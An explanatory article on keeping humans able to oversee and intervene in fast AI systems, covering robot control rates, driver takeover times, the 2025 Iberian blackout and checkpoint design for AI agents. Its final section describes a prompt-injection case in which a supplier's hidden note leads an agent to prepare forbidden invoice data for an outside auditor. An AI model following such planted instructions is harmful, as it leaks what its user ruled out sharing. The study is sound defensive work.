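# Human oversight of AI systems that act faster than people can intervene

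## What a human checkpoint is and when automation removes it

Human oversight of an AI system means that people can see what the system is doing, judge it, and change the outcome if they disagree. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what a reviewer needs for this: usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene, and a means of changing the result. Fast automation takes away the time, which leaves the other three of little use. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which deals with control over the companies that build frontier AI, uses the term "temporal capacity" for what is lost, the ability to intervene while it still makes a difference.

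A software agent reads an invoice, fills in a payment order, and then waits for someone in accounts to approve it. If that person is at lunch, the payment goes out an hour late, and usually nothing worse happens. By contrast, Helix 02, a model from the robotics company Figure, sends commands to a humanoid robot's joints a thousand times a second, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*. If it waited for approval in the middle of a stride, even for half a second, the robot might well fall before the answer came.

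The stop in the payment agent is a *checkpoint*: a point at which a system waits for a person to approve, correct or reject a step before going on. A *phased workflow* is work that an AI agent does in separable steps, between which somebody can make it wait. (A workflow can be phased and still contain no checkpoint at all. The steps are separable whether or not anyone has bothered to put a stop between them.)

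A *control loop* is one cycle of measuring a state, choosing an action, carrying it out and measuring again. Helix 02's lowest layer reads the robot's joint positions and body motion, computes a command for each motor, and takes new readings a millisecond later. *Continuous control* is a series of such cycles in which the system cannot wait for a person between one cycle and the next. The cycles are discrete, but the process they control is continuous, since gravity keeps pulling on the robot between commands.

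Two labels for the human role are common. A *human in the loop* approves each action, while a *human on the loop* watches and may intervene. If the person does nothing, the machine waits in the first arrangement but carries on in the second. Somebody on the loop therefore needs to notice a problem while there is still enough time to act on it.

*Temporal compression* here means shortening the time between a machine's decision and its effect until a person can no longer review the decision before it takes effect. The phrase has no settled meaning. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) uses "compression" for the few months in which AI overtakes human experts at a task, which leaves supervisors without hands-on familiarity with the work. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the shrinking time that policymakers have to respond to advances in robotics.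 You On AI Encyclopedia's *Temporal Compression in AI Ethics* applies it to the gap between recognising an ethical problem and facing the consequences. These uses all concern how fast AI changes a profession or a society. The definition here concerns the speed of a control loop, which can be too fast for review even if the technology behind it has not changed in decades.

### Slow planners above fast controllers

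One machine can contain both kinds of operation. Figure's *Helix* describes the original Helix system, which has two parts. A vision-language model (a neural network that takes in images and text) with 7 billion parameters processes the camera image and the spoken or written instruction 7 to 9 times a second. It condenses them into a plan, a single list of numbers representing what the robot should do. A much smaller network of 80 million parameters combines that plan with fresh camera images and sets targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. The two run as separate processes on separate processors, and the fast one uses the newest plan available instead of waiting for the slow one. At these rates, each plan is used for about 22 to 29 fast cycles.

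Helix 02 extends the 200 Hz layer to the whole body and adds a third layer beneath it, a 10-million-parameter network that issues joint commands at 1,000 Hz. Figure publishes no rate for the planner in this version, saying only that it "reasons slowly about goals". These specifications come from the company and cover how often the robot acts, not how well. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rates for its demonstration and did not say how many attempts the footage took. Figure has since presented a successor, Helix 2.5, and Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports on its tests in 30 homes.

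*WB-WAM* (September 2026) reports how fast each layer runs in a research system that controls a humanoid robot. The main model predicts 32 movements at a time. The robot carries out the first 20 at 20 per second, so the model takes in new observations about once a second. A second network, which tracks the intended motion, runs at 50 Hz, and a separate loop sends motor commands at 500 Hz. The tracker therefore makes about 50 decisions, and the motors receive about 500 commands, for each decision of the main model.

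The pattern is fairly widespread. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes GR00T N1, in which a 10 Hz reasoning module feeds a 120 Hz action module, and another system with a 2 Hz planner above a 30 Hz policy. The survey uses "System 0" for conventional controllers that engineers derive from equations, but Figure uses the same name for a neural network that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Readers therefore can't tell from the name whether a robot's fastest layer involves AI.

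A person can only approve actions in the slow layer. The original Helix continuously estimates how much of its task is complete, which makes it easier to string behaviours together. The boundary between two behaviours, such as "open the dishwasher" and "carry the bowls to the counter", is a natural place for a checkpoint. The robot would stand and wait there with its balance loop still running. Some research planners already ask a person for help. The survey's examples are KnowNo and IntroPlan, which use a language model's confidence in its options to produce a set of plausible next actions and ask for help if the set does not contain exactly one action.

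Even then, the correction has to pass from the slow system to the fast one. *Leap-VLA* (2026) notes that in one such design, Fast-in-Slow, the fast system uses the slow system's latest output regardless of its age. If someone changes the plan in a system like that, the robot keeps following the old plan until the next update.

### The scale of decision times

Outside robotics, the range is even wider. A messaging platform falls near the short end. The engineer Rahul Chandel recalls in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, an opinion post for Communications of the ACM, that it delivered two million confirmations, notifications and compliance alerts per second, with delays of less than a millisecond. Computer intrusions fall in the middle. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites the security company CrowdStrike for a case in which an intruder took 27 seconds to spread from one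 machine to others, which is called "lateral movement".

| Time | What happens | Is AI involved? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 millisecond | A platform passes on a message | Not described as AI | Communications of the ACM |
| 1 millisecond | Helix 02 sends new joint commands | Yes | Figure |
| 20 milliseconds | A humanoid's tracking network updates | Yes | *WB-WAM* |
| 110–140 milliseconds | The original Helix refreshes its plan | Yes | Figure |
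| 1 second | A humanoid's main model replans | Yes | *WB-WAM* |
| 27 seconds | An intruder spreads through a network | Not stated | *Governing at Machine Speed* |
| 4 minutes | Helix 02 unloads and reloads a dishwasher | Yes | Figure |
| Days | Compliance staff approve a decision | No, people do this | Communications of the ACM |
| 200 hours | Helix 02 runs a logistics operation | Yes | Infobae |

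Better-known kinds of automation fall on the same scale. Electronic trading systems react within microseconds. A relay that protects a power line typically trips within a few hundredths of a second, and automatic emergency braking in a car takes between tenths of a second and about a second. Automatic insulin pumps commonly recalculate the dose every five minutes, while a coding agent may work for minutes or hours before anyone reads the result. Relays and pumps mostly run on conventional control rules, trading systems mix rules with machine learning, and coding agents are AI throughout.

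The table lists both how often a system decides and how long a job lasts. A long job can consist of very short decisions. If Helix 02's lowest layer ran at its stated rate for all 200 hours of the logistics operation, it issued about 720 million rounds of joint commands. A supervisor could have overseen the operation by checking on the robot every morning, but those checks would not have affected any single command.

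### Three causes of a lost checkpoint

A system's place on the scale does not explain why nobody is checking it. The reason depends on what would happen if the machine waited for a person. Physics rules out waiting only when the process is so fast that the delay itself would do damage. In other cases, one wait would be harmless, but there are far too many decisions to wait for each one. In still others, waiting would only take time or cost money, and the operator has removed the pause.

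A robot simulation experiment gives some idea of what happens when a physical process is checked less often than it needs to be. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests how well robot models cope with hardware changes, including a cut in the control rate from 20 commands a second to 5. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, plans eight commands at a time, so the cut lengthened the gap between its observations of the scene from 400 milliseconds to 1.6 seconds. Performance fell. Moving without fresh observations accounted for about 78 percent of the loss, and the time limit accounted for about 12 percent. The arm's achievable speed stayed at about 94 percent of normal because each command now moved it farther.

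(A second model, π0.5, looks again after every five commands. In its case the time limit explained about 61 percent of the loss, which fits the same explanation: it had never been as blind to begin with.)

Whether a robot can wait for a person depends on its task and surroundings as well as its update rate. An arm over a table of motionless objects can hold still while someone thinks, because the scene won't change. A robot in mid-stride can't wait, and neither can an arm reaching for something on a moving belt. Whether a person could intervene in time therefore has to be calculated for each case.

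A high volume of messages can make human review hopeless even when no single message is urgent. If a reviewer spent one second on each message that Chandel's platform sent, reviewing a single second of traffic would take about 23 days without sleep. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and describes how reviewers come to trust the output too readily and stop keeping their own picture of the task, how repeated requests wear them down, and how approval becomes a reflex. In time they may lose the skill to judge the work. All of this can happen well before any failure gets through, which makes it hard to spot from outside.

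Volume can also overwhelm a human on the loop, because monitoring takes work. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites a survey in which organisations reported 82 percent confidence in their governance of AI agents but actively monitored only 47.1 percent of the agents they had deployed. About half of the deployed agents therefore had nobody actively on the loop. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them, which the paper emphasises, is not a meaningful quantity.

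A disturbing example of approval without scrutiny comes from war. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), drawing on reporting by Human Rights Watch and others, describes officers who approved the outputs of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic and did not examine the logic behind the classification. The officers were formally in the loop, and the systems did not proceed without their approval. The paper attributes such failures to haste, lack of access to the underlying data, and institutions that reward speed over verification. These conditions resulted from human choices that could have been made differently.

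The remaining cause is an operator removing a pause to gain speed. Chandel complains that fraud detectors flag threats in milliseconds while human approvals take days, and that every new algorithm set off weeks of legal review. He proposes building the rules into the software instead. A reader objected in the comments that governance requires those who govern to be separate from what they govern. Chandel answered that he had routine compliance in mind, and that for anything high-stakes the system must halt and pass the matter to a person. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who decides which cases are high-stakes. The approvals were physically possible, since staff were carrying them out, and neither side claims otherwise.

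Better engineering can also remove a pause as a side effect. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the planning model in Google DeepMind's robot family can think about the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one, which eliminates the halts typical of earlier systems. (Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced a newer action model for the family in November.) Those halts were not put there for oversight, but they gave bystanders a moment to object. That moment is lost when a robot moves straight from one step to the next, unless a designer deliberately restores it.

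Competition also pushes people to delegate decisions to AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that individual moves in a cyber operation can be very fast, but the whole operation goes at the pace of the people who must agree on its aims. Its speed depends largely on how much they are willing to delegate. On this account, fear that a rival is handing decisions to AI may do more to speed up delegation than any real advance in AI capabilities. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a similar feedback loop, in which faster decisions create pressure for even faster ones.

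Cyber defence fits the division least well. The defender cannot slow down an intruder who spreads in 27 seconds, so for the defender the limit is about as hard as a physical one, although no law of nature sets it. *Governing at Machine Speed* calls timely human action here an "architectural impossibility". That seems right when a person must notice, evaluate, escalate and then act. It is less obviously right when a person is already watching and has the authority to disconnect a machine without asking anyone, because escalation is a rule the organisation can change. For attacks too fast even for that, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that an accountable person decide in advance which actions the automated system may take alone. It regards approval of each action as a show of oversight that would be dropped in practice.

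The distinction between the causes matters for any rule that assigns human control by risk. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes full autonomy for routine tasks, human supervision for moderate risks, and, for high-risk operations such as surgical robots and autonomous weapons, a human who makes the final decision while the AI only assists. The scheme works where high risk and ample time go together, as in planning an operation. But the riskiest moments of a physical process are often the fastest. A surgeon can decide where to cut and can stop the procedure, but the control loops that hold the instrument steady run without the surgeon's approval. The rule needs another way to give a person the final say over those loops, and it would have to take effect before the instrument moves.

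## Working out whether a person can intervene in time

Nobody expects a surgeon to approve a command that lasts a millisecond. The doubtful cases run over seconds or minutes, where a person might manage to step in and organisations tend to assume that they will. Simple arithmetic can test that assumption. A person can intervene in time only if

**detect + notice + understand + decide + act + take effect < intervention window**

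Each item on the left is a length of time. The *intervention window* is the time from the first detectable sign of trouble to the last moment when someone can prevent the harm. A system that stops at a checkpoint passes easily because it waits as long as the person needs. The sum matters for continuous control, and for people who are on the loop rather than in it.

| Term | What the time covers | How to estimate it |
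|---|---|---|
| Detect | From the first sign to an alarm or a visible change on a display | Replay recorded or simulated faults through the real sensors and alarm rules |
| Notice | From the alarm to the moment the person attends to it | Trigger unannounced alarms during ordinary shifts, including night shifts |
| Understand | Until the person knows what is wrong and where it is heading | Freeze an exercise partway and ask |
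| Decide | Choosing a response and getting any permission it needs | Run drills with the real reporting lines |
| Act | Reaching and operating the control | Time people at the real workstation |
| Take effect | From the command to a sufficient change in the process | Run engineering tests in the worst conditions allowed |

The window for intervening closes when the correction has to be working, which is later than the last useful moment to press the button. A measurement that stops at the button press already excludes the time the correction takes to work, so that time shouldn't be subtracted again. Engineers can estimate the window by simulating a fault and applying the correction later and later until it stops helping. Because the result varies with the fault and the conditions, the figure to use is the shortest window among the failures the person is supposed to catch.

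Adding the times assumes that the steps happen one after another. People can overlap them, for instance by moving a foot to the brake before working out what is ahead, so the sum can slightly overestimate the total time. Leaving steps out is probably the more common mistake. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that an overseer needs both to recognise that action is necessary and to have the control to carry it out. A test that runs from the alarm to the moment a hand touches a switch may leave out most of the time needed to understand the situation and all of the time the action needs to take effect. In a robot with a slow planner above a fast controller, the time to take effect includes the wait until the controller picks up the changed plan.

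Average response time is the wrong figure for this calculation because it doesn't show how often the operator is too slow. If a system needs intervention once a week and the operator is too slow in 5 percent of cases, the operator will fail two or three times a year, even though the average response may be fast enough. The test therefore needs a tolerable failure rate, and the time within which people respond in all but that share of cases. If the organisation can tolerate one failure in a thousand, it needs to know how long the slowest one in a thousand responses takes, and a trial with forty participants can't establish that.

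The terms are also correlated. A tired operator, for example, is likely to be slow to notice, understand and decide. Measuring each term separately and combining them as if they were independent will underestimate how often they are all long at once. It's safer to time the whole response from start to finish, and to count people who never respond as failures instead of dropping them from the data.

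### How long drivers take to regain control

The best measurements come from *conditionally automated driving*, in which the car drives itself and asks the driver to take over when it reaches the limits of what it can handle. Researchers in the field call this *handover* a takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It defines the time budget, which is how much warning the car gives before it reaches its limit, as the takeover time plus a buffer. This is close to the inequality above. The takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first conscious input, and the buffer has to cover the rest of the manoeuvre and any error in the estimate.

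An earlier meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which the review summarises, covered 520 takeover cases. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. Individual drivers' times varied more widely. Four vehicle manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers in real cars, with means between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. These faster times may partly reflect trained test drivers who expect to intervene. Such cars generally use AI to perceive the road, while a simulator can imitate automation with a script that contains no AI.

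Takeover times are typically skewed to the right, with a long tail of slow drivers. In a 2015 experiment by Melcher and colleagues, drivers travelling at 100 km/h had 10 seconds to take over. The median time was 3.5 seconds, but times ranged from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds.

To see what the tail can do, suppose a car travels at 100 km/h towards an obstacle 7 seconds away, or 194 metres. Hard braking on a dry road might take off about 8 metres per second every second, which would stop the car in about 48 metres. A driver who starts to brake hard after 3.5 seconds stops with roughly 49 metres to spare. A driver who needs 6.7 seconds has only 8 metres left, and hits the obstacle at about 90 km/h. Anyone who takes longer than about 5.3 seconds will hit it. (Melcher's slowest drivers might have hurried if they had been given 7 seconds instead of 10, so this illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't predict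 a crash rate.)

Researchers also disagree about when a takeover has happened. Some measure takeover time up to the moment the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues measure it up to the first conscious input, which studies usually identify by a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 percent. They prefer this measure partly because drivers take nearly the same time to get physically ready in different scenarios, which suggests that getting ready is close to a reflex. Having hands on the wheel is therefore weak evidence that the driver has understood the scene.

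People can act deliberately before they understand the situation. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers who had 7 seconds to respond first steered or braked after 2.89 seconds on average. That left more than four seconds, but the drivers still had low *situation awareness* when they acted. Situation awareness means perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

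People also adjust to the time they have. In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and found mean takeover times of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, respectively. A driver who responds quickly in an urgent test may therefore have skipped part of understanding the situation, which can make the inequality appear to hold. Liang and colleagues calculate that the budgets recommended in a set of such experiments left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, compared with a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Drivers therefore need more time after their first input than before it.

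A longer warning doesn't always help, because drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm. The review favours time budgets that adapt to the driver and the road, although vehicle handover rules set fixed times, as does a proposal for weapons, which sets five seconds. To adapt the budget, the car must predict how slowly a particular driver will respond before it asks them to take over, and this is hard to predict for the drivers who need the most time.

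Recent experiments examine the scene and the driver's state more closely. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) crossed three traffic densities with three distracting tasks to separate the effect of situation awareness from that of spare mental capacity. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) put 38 licensed drivers in a simulator. Each driver took over in six situations, one for each combination of hazard (a pedestrian walking into the road or a crashed car blocking a lane) and additional task (none, a conversation or a memory exercise).

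The researchers timed each manoeuvre from the driver's first input until the driver had stopped, changed lane or passed the hazard, so their result covers the time to act and take effect, not takeover time. The type of hazard mattered most, with pedestrians leading to longer and more variable manoeuvres than the crashed car. The secondary tasks had smaller effects on how people handled the vehicle. An operator who times interventions only on an easy, stationary hazard will therefore underestimate the time needed for a moving one.

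The small effect of distraction deserves less weight because the simulator recorded vehicle data only once a second, which can blur modest differences. Azimi and colleagues also excluded trials in which they could identify no control input. That makes sense in a study of manoeuvres, but an intervention test has to count drivers who never respond.

Experiments also make taking over easier for drivers than it is in real use. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) reports a simulator study at Delft in which participants practised for ten minutes and then took over nine times. Each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had started. Although participants were busy with a memory task, they knew a request was coming and had not been idle for long. In contrast, someone who supervises a reliable machine may wait months for the first alarm.

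### What long monitoring does to people

People get worse at catching failures when they watch a process that seldom fails. This has three well-documented causes, which lengthen different parts of the time a person needs to intervene.

*Vigilance loss* is the decline in detection during a long watch. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial one step every second and report when it occasionally jumped two steps. They missed about one jump in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that. The task was easy, but people could not keep up their initial detection rate over a two-hour watch. This suggests that an organisation should measure the time to notice at the end of a shift as well as at the start.

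A person can also be awake and looking at the right screen without understanding what it shows. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave participants a navigation task with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a rule-based form of AI. When the system failed, participants who had left more of the work to it had poorer situation awareness and took longer to decide what to do. Their comprehension of the situation suffered much more than their perception of its elements. An operator with this problem needs more time to understand what is happening, and a camera that checks whether their eyes are on the screen could easily miss it.

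*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation, or to assume that all is well when it gives no alert. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computerised aid that alerted them to events needing attention but missed a few. People with the aid caught 59 percent of the events it missed, while people without one caught 97 percent, although both groups had accurate gauges in plain view. There is therefore no upper limit on how long a person may take to notice an event that the aid misses. The aid was conventional software, but the bias doesn't depend on how the aid works, and a more reliable AI could well strengthen it.

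The three problems tend to occur together in real supervision. In the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the test vehicle's safety driver had looked away from the road. Azimi and colleagues cite evidence that prolonged passive monitoring slows takeovers and raises the risk of a crash when automation fails. Training helps with some of this, but an organisation that calculates its response times from fresh participants who expect to intervene is measuring its staff's best-case performance.

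### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The electricity grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within about a minute and a half. The main technical account is the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), by 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Protection relays, conventional controllers and human operators together caused the blackout, rather than AI, and a manual step was part of the problem.

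The grid's voltage rose too high. To hold voltage down, equipment has to absorb *reactive power*, which is energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. Conventional power stations and modern wind and solar plants can adjust how much they absorb as the voltage changes, but Spain had its wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they produced. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that when high voltage made a plant disconnect, the plant stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines carried less load. Both effects raised the voltage further, which caused the next plant to disconnect.

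| Time | What happened | Seconds before synchronism began to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages began to rise at many points | 79 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, cutting off 355 MW | 22 |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz tripped, with a loss of 727 MW | 3 |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces tripped, with a loss of 928 MW | 2 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 0 |

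The window was therefore at most 79 seconds, and that is generous. The cascade may have become unstoppable before 12:33:19, and somebody would have had to recognise the voltage rise as dangerous the moment it began. Bialek dates a particularly steep rise near Granada from about 12:32:20, which leaves 59 seconds. By the time the transformer tripped there were 22. (The times are less tidy than they look. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's caveat that poorly synchronised data made the exact order of many events hard to establish.)

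Detection alone could have used up nearly all the time operators had to intervene. Transmission voltages in Spain stayed below the legal maximum of 435 kilovolts until 12:33:18, even though plants were already disconnecting, so an alarm set at that limit would have left about a second to act. According to pv magazine, operators also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying. They would have had to infer the shortage from its effects.

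A *shunt reactor* is a large coil that absorbs reactive power when operators connect it to the grid. ENTSO-E reports that about 58 percent of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to switch the rest by hand, which took too long. Some of the disconnected capacity had been in use only minutes earlier. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that operators had disconnected reactors when the voltage was low during two episodes of oscillation in the preceding half hour. Connecting reactors by hand had helped to steady the voltage until 12:32, while the problem was developing over minutes. Once it began developing over seconds, operators had no time to decide on reconnecting these reactors and then switch them.

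The panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors. Bialek notes that about half of the shunt reactors in France can already connect automatically when voltage rises quickly.

How much difference automatic switching would have made is less certain. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, maintained that its reactors had worked correctly and that static equipment of this kind can't replace the dynamic control that power stations were supposed to provide. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) quotes the operator as replying to the final report that "Red Eléctrica did not fail." The operator has an obvious interest in this argument, but the panel did find that several large power stations had not provided the control expected of them, and it named no single cause. Its simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive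 power could have prevented the cascade, but they don't establish that switching the remaining reactors automatically would have been enough.

Decisions people made without time pressure also shaped the outcome. Operators reconnected lines and reduced exports to damp the oscillations. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) notes that these were pre-defined measures. They damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, which made the next problem worse. The people who could most easily have prevented the blackout had months to act, compared with about a minute for those in the control room. During those months, nobody required wind and solar plants to respond to voltage, although the grid operator had identified the shortfall and was waiting for regulatory approval to change the rules.

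### What to do when a person would be too slow

If the operator would be slightly too slow, better displays or the authority to act without a phone call may save enough time. If the total response time is still longer than the time available, the organisation can extend the time available, automate the response, restrict the system's use, or not deploy it.

Slowing a process or keeping it further from the point of harm gives a person more time to intervene. A car can drive more slowly or detect hazards from further away. Spain could keep its 400-kilovolt network within the usual European range of 380 to 420 kilovolts, as the panel recommended, which would leave a larger margin before plants disconnect. This approach keeps a person able to help, but it reduces speed or capacity every day for the sake of rare emergencies. Extra time also helps only up to a point, because a person who gets warnings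 long before anything happens may stop believing them.

An automatic response removes the time a person needs to respond, but detecting the problem, acting and taking effect still take time. It also covers only the failures its designers had in mind. Spain and Portugal had an automatic defence that disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls, a sign of too little generation. It worked as designed on 28 April, but the problem was high voltage. Bialek explains that disconnecting customers raised the voltage further, although blocking the disconnections would not have saved the grid. A company that chooses automation therefore needs evidence in advance that the automatic response suits the failure.

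Restricting the use means running the system only where a person has enough time to intervene. An automated car might operate at low speed on roads without pedestrians, or a robot might work behind a barrier where a fall would hurt nobody. The intervention test then has to cover every condition the restriction permits, including rare ones. Restrictions also gradually lose their effect if an operator relaxes them one at a time without repeating the calculation.

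If none of these brings the risk down to a tolerable level, the remaining choice is not to deploy. Deploying anyway and assigning someone to watch risks creating false confidence. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it. If people have 20 seconds to intervene and the slowest responses that matter take 40, adding a second person to watch the same screen will not close the gap.

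## Placing human checkpoints in agent workflows

When an agent can wait for human review, the main constraint is the reviewer's attention rather than the time available to intervene. The workflow's designer therefore has to decide which steps a person should review.

An obvious first step is to list everything the agent can do, then mark the actions that are hard to undo and those that affect people outside the team. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) distinguish between reading, writing something that others can still change, and committing to a change such as a payment. They point out that whether an action is reversible depends on the action, not on who authorised it. For example, a mistaken payment is just as hard to recover when a manager has approved it.

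For an agent that pays invoices, the list might look like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Does it affect outsiders? | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | There is nothing to undo | No | Prior permission |
| Draft a payment order | Yes, by deleting the draft | No | Prior permission |
| Match an invoice to an order when the amounts disagree | Yes | Not yet | Escalation |
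| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | Yes | Fixed checkpoint |
| Send a payment | Only if the bank or the recipient cooperates | Yes | Fixed checkpoint |

The rows are less clear-cut than they look. Reading can expose secrets or bring in text that an attacker has planted to redirect the agent (a *prompt injection*), so read permission should be limited to named sources. A mistaken change to bank details is easy to reverse the same day, but until someone notices it, every later payment goes to the wrong account.

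Outsiders have their own column because they never see the approval request. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The user may lose nothing by approving that step carelessly.

### Fixed checkpoints, escalation and prior permission

A *fixed checkpoint* stops the agent at a chosen step every time, however confident the agent is. It interrupts the work even when nothing is wrong, which is most of the time, but it leaves the best record of the three arrangements. An auditor knows in advance where the reviews should be, so a payment with no recorded approval is evidence that someone bypassed the checkpoint.

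An approval record shows only that somebody clicked. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes that each request include the state of the task, the proposed action, the agent's confidence and the limits that apply. Real prompts often contain much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and file systems, and attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effects on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

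With *escalation*, the agent works on its own and stops to ask a human when it judges that it shouldn't continue alone, for example, because its instructions conflict. This reduces interruptions, but an agent that is confidently wrong won't stop. The record of escalations also omits the cases where the agent should have asked but didn't.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When the agent stopped, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches about 35 percent of the time and to seek approval for an action 11 percent of the time. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

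Designers can also tie escalation to events that don't depend on the agent's self-assessment. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI model checks actions and blocks risky ones. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent must stop and turn to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Recent mistakes are another possible trigger. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) analysed two collections of agent records and found that taking earlier errors into account improved forecasts of new ones. Their method for deciding when a person should take over has so far run only on synthetic data.

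*Prior permission* means that a person decides beforehand what the agent may do without asking, such as editing files in one folder. It is a small-scale form of anticipatory oversight, in which people set a system's limits before it acts. The person does this work at the start and again whenever circumstances change. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a finding, from a review of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. The record is the rule and a log of the agent's actions under it. Because no person judges each action, responsibility for a bad one traces back to whoever wrote the rule.

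People who are tired of approval prompts tend to write broad rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had created a standing rule for shell commands. Many had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly everything.

### Letting routine steps run

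An opinion article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues for dividing an agent's work into fast and slow paths. On the fast path, routine and reversible steps go ahead within limits that people have set and can withdraw. The slow path, where the agent must wait, is for steps that have irreversible consequences, affect outside systems, involve sensitive data or use a tool in an unfamiliar way. If every step has to wait, delays build up until the system is unusable or staff quietly bypass the controls.

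The saving could be large. Using Claude to classify actions on the interface through which other companies use its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent were irreversible. If that held for a given agent, checkpoints on irreversible steps alone would stop it about 8 times in 1,000 actions. (About half of that traffic was software engineering, where undoing things is unusually easy. A bank or a hospital should expect more stops, and reversible actions that affect outsiders would add to them.)

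The better argument for fast paths is that they save reviewers' attention, because someone who has just approved fifty harmless commands is less able to judge the next one well. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 3 percent of individual permission requests but 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. The gap suggests that people read plans, though it doesn't measure vigilance, since some users must have rejected a plan because they wanted something else. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists products, including the coding agent Devin, that ask users to approve the plan instead of each step.

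Choosing which steps need human approval by looking at them one at a time assumes that each can be judged on its own, but a series of harmless steps can add up to harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file has an ordinary name, but sending it would give the auditor the invoice rows that the user had ruled out sharing.

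The objection is serious, but it applies equally to approving every step, because a reviewer who sees each step alone can't notice the problem either. The remedy is to show the reviewer at the slow step how the agent got there. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions on requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. People who saw an ordinary short prompt approved 55.0 percent of the forbidden requests. With the exact details of the action, the share fell to 43.3 percent, and with the user's original instruction and a full history, it fell to 32.5 percent. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, arranged to connect the pending action to the earlier steps that led to it, and approved 24.2 percent.

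That last improvement is uncertain, since the statistical interval includes the possibility of no effect. Where a violation depended on several steps, both groups with the history approved 7 out of 30. The extra information also made people slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests. The study was exploratory, and its volunteers were judging invented work for no particular organisation. Still, the study's best-informed reviewers approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests, which is a concern for any organisation that relies on a slow path.

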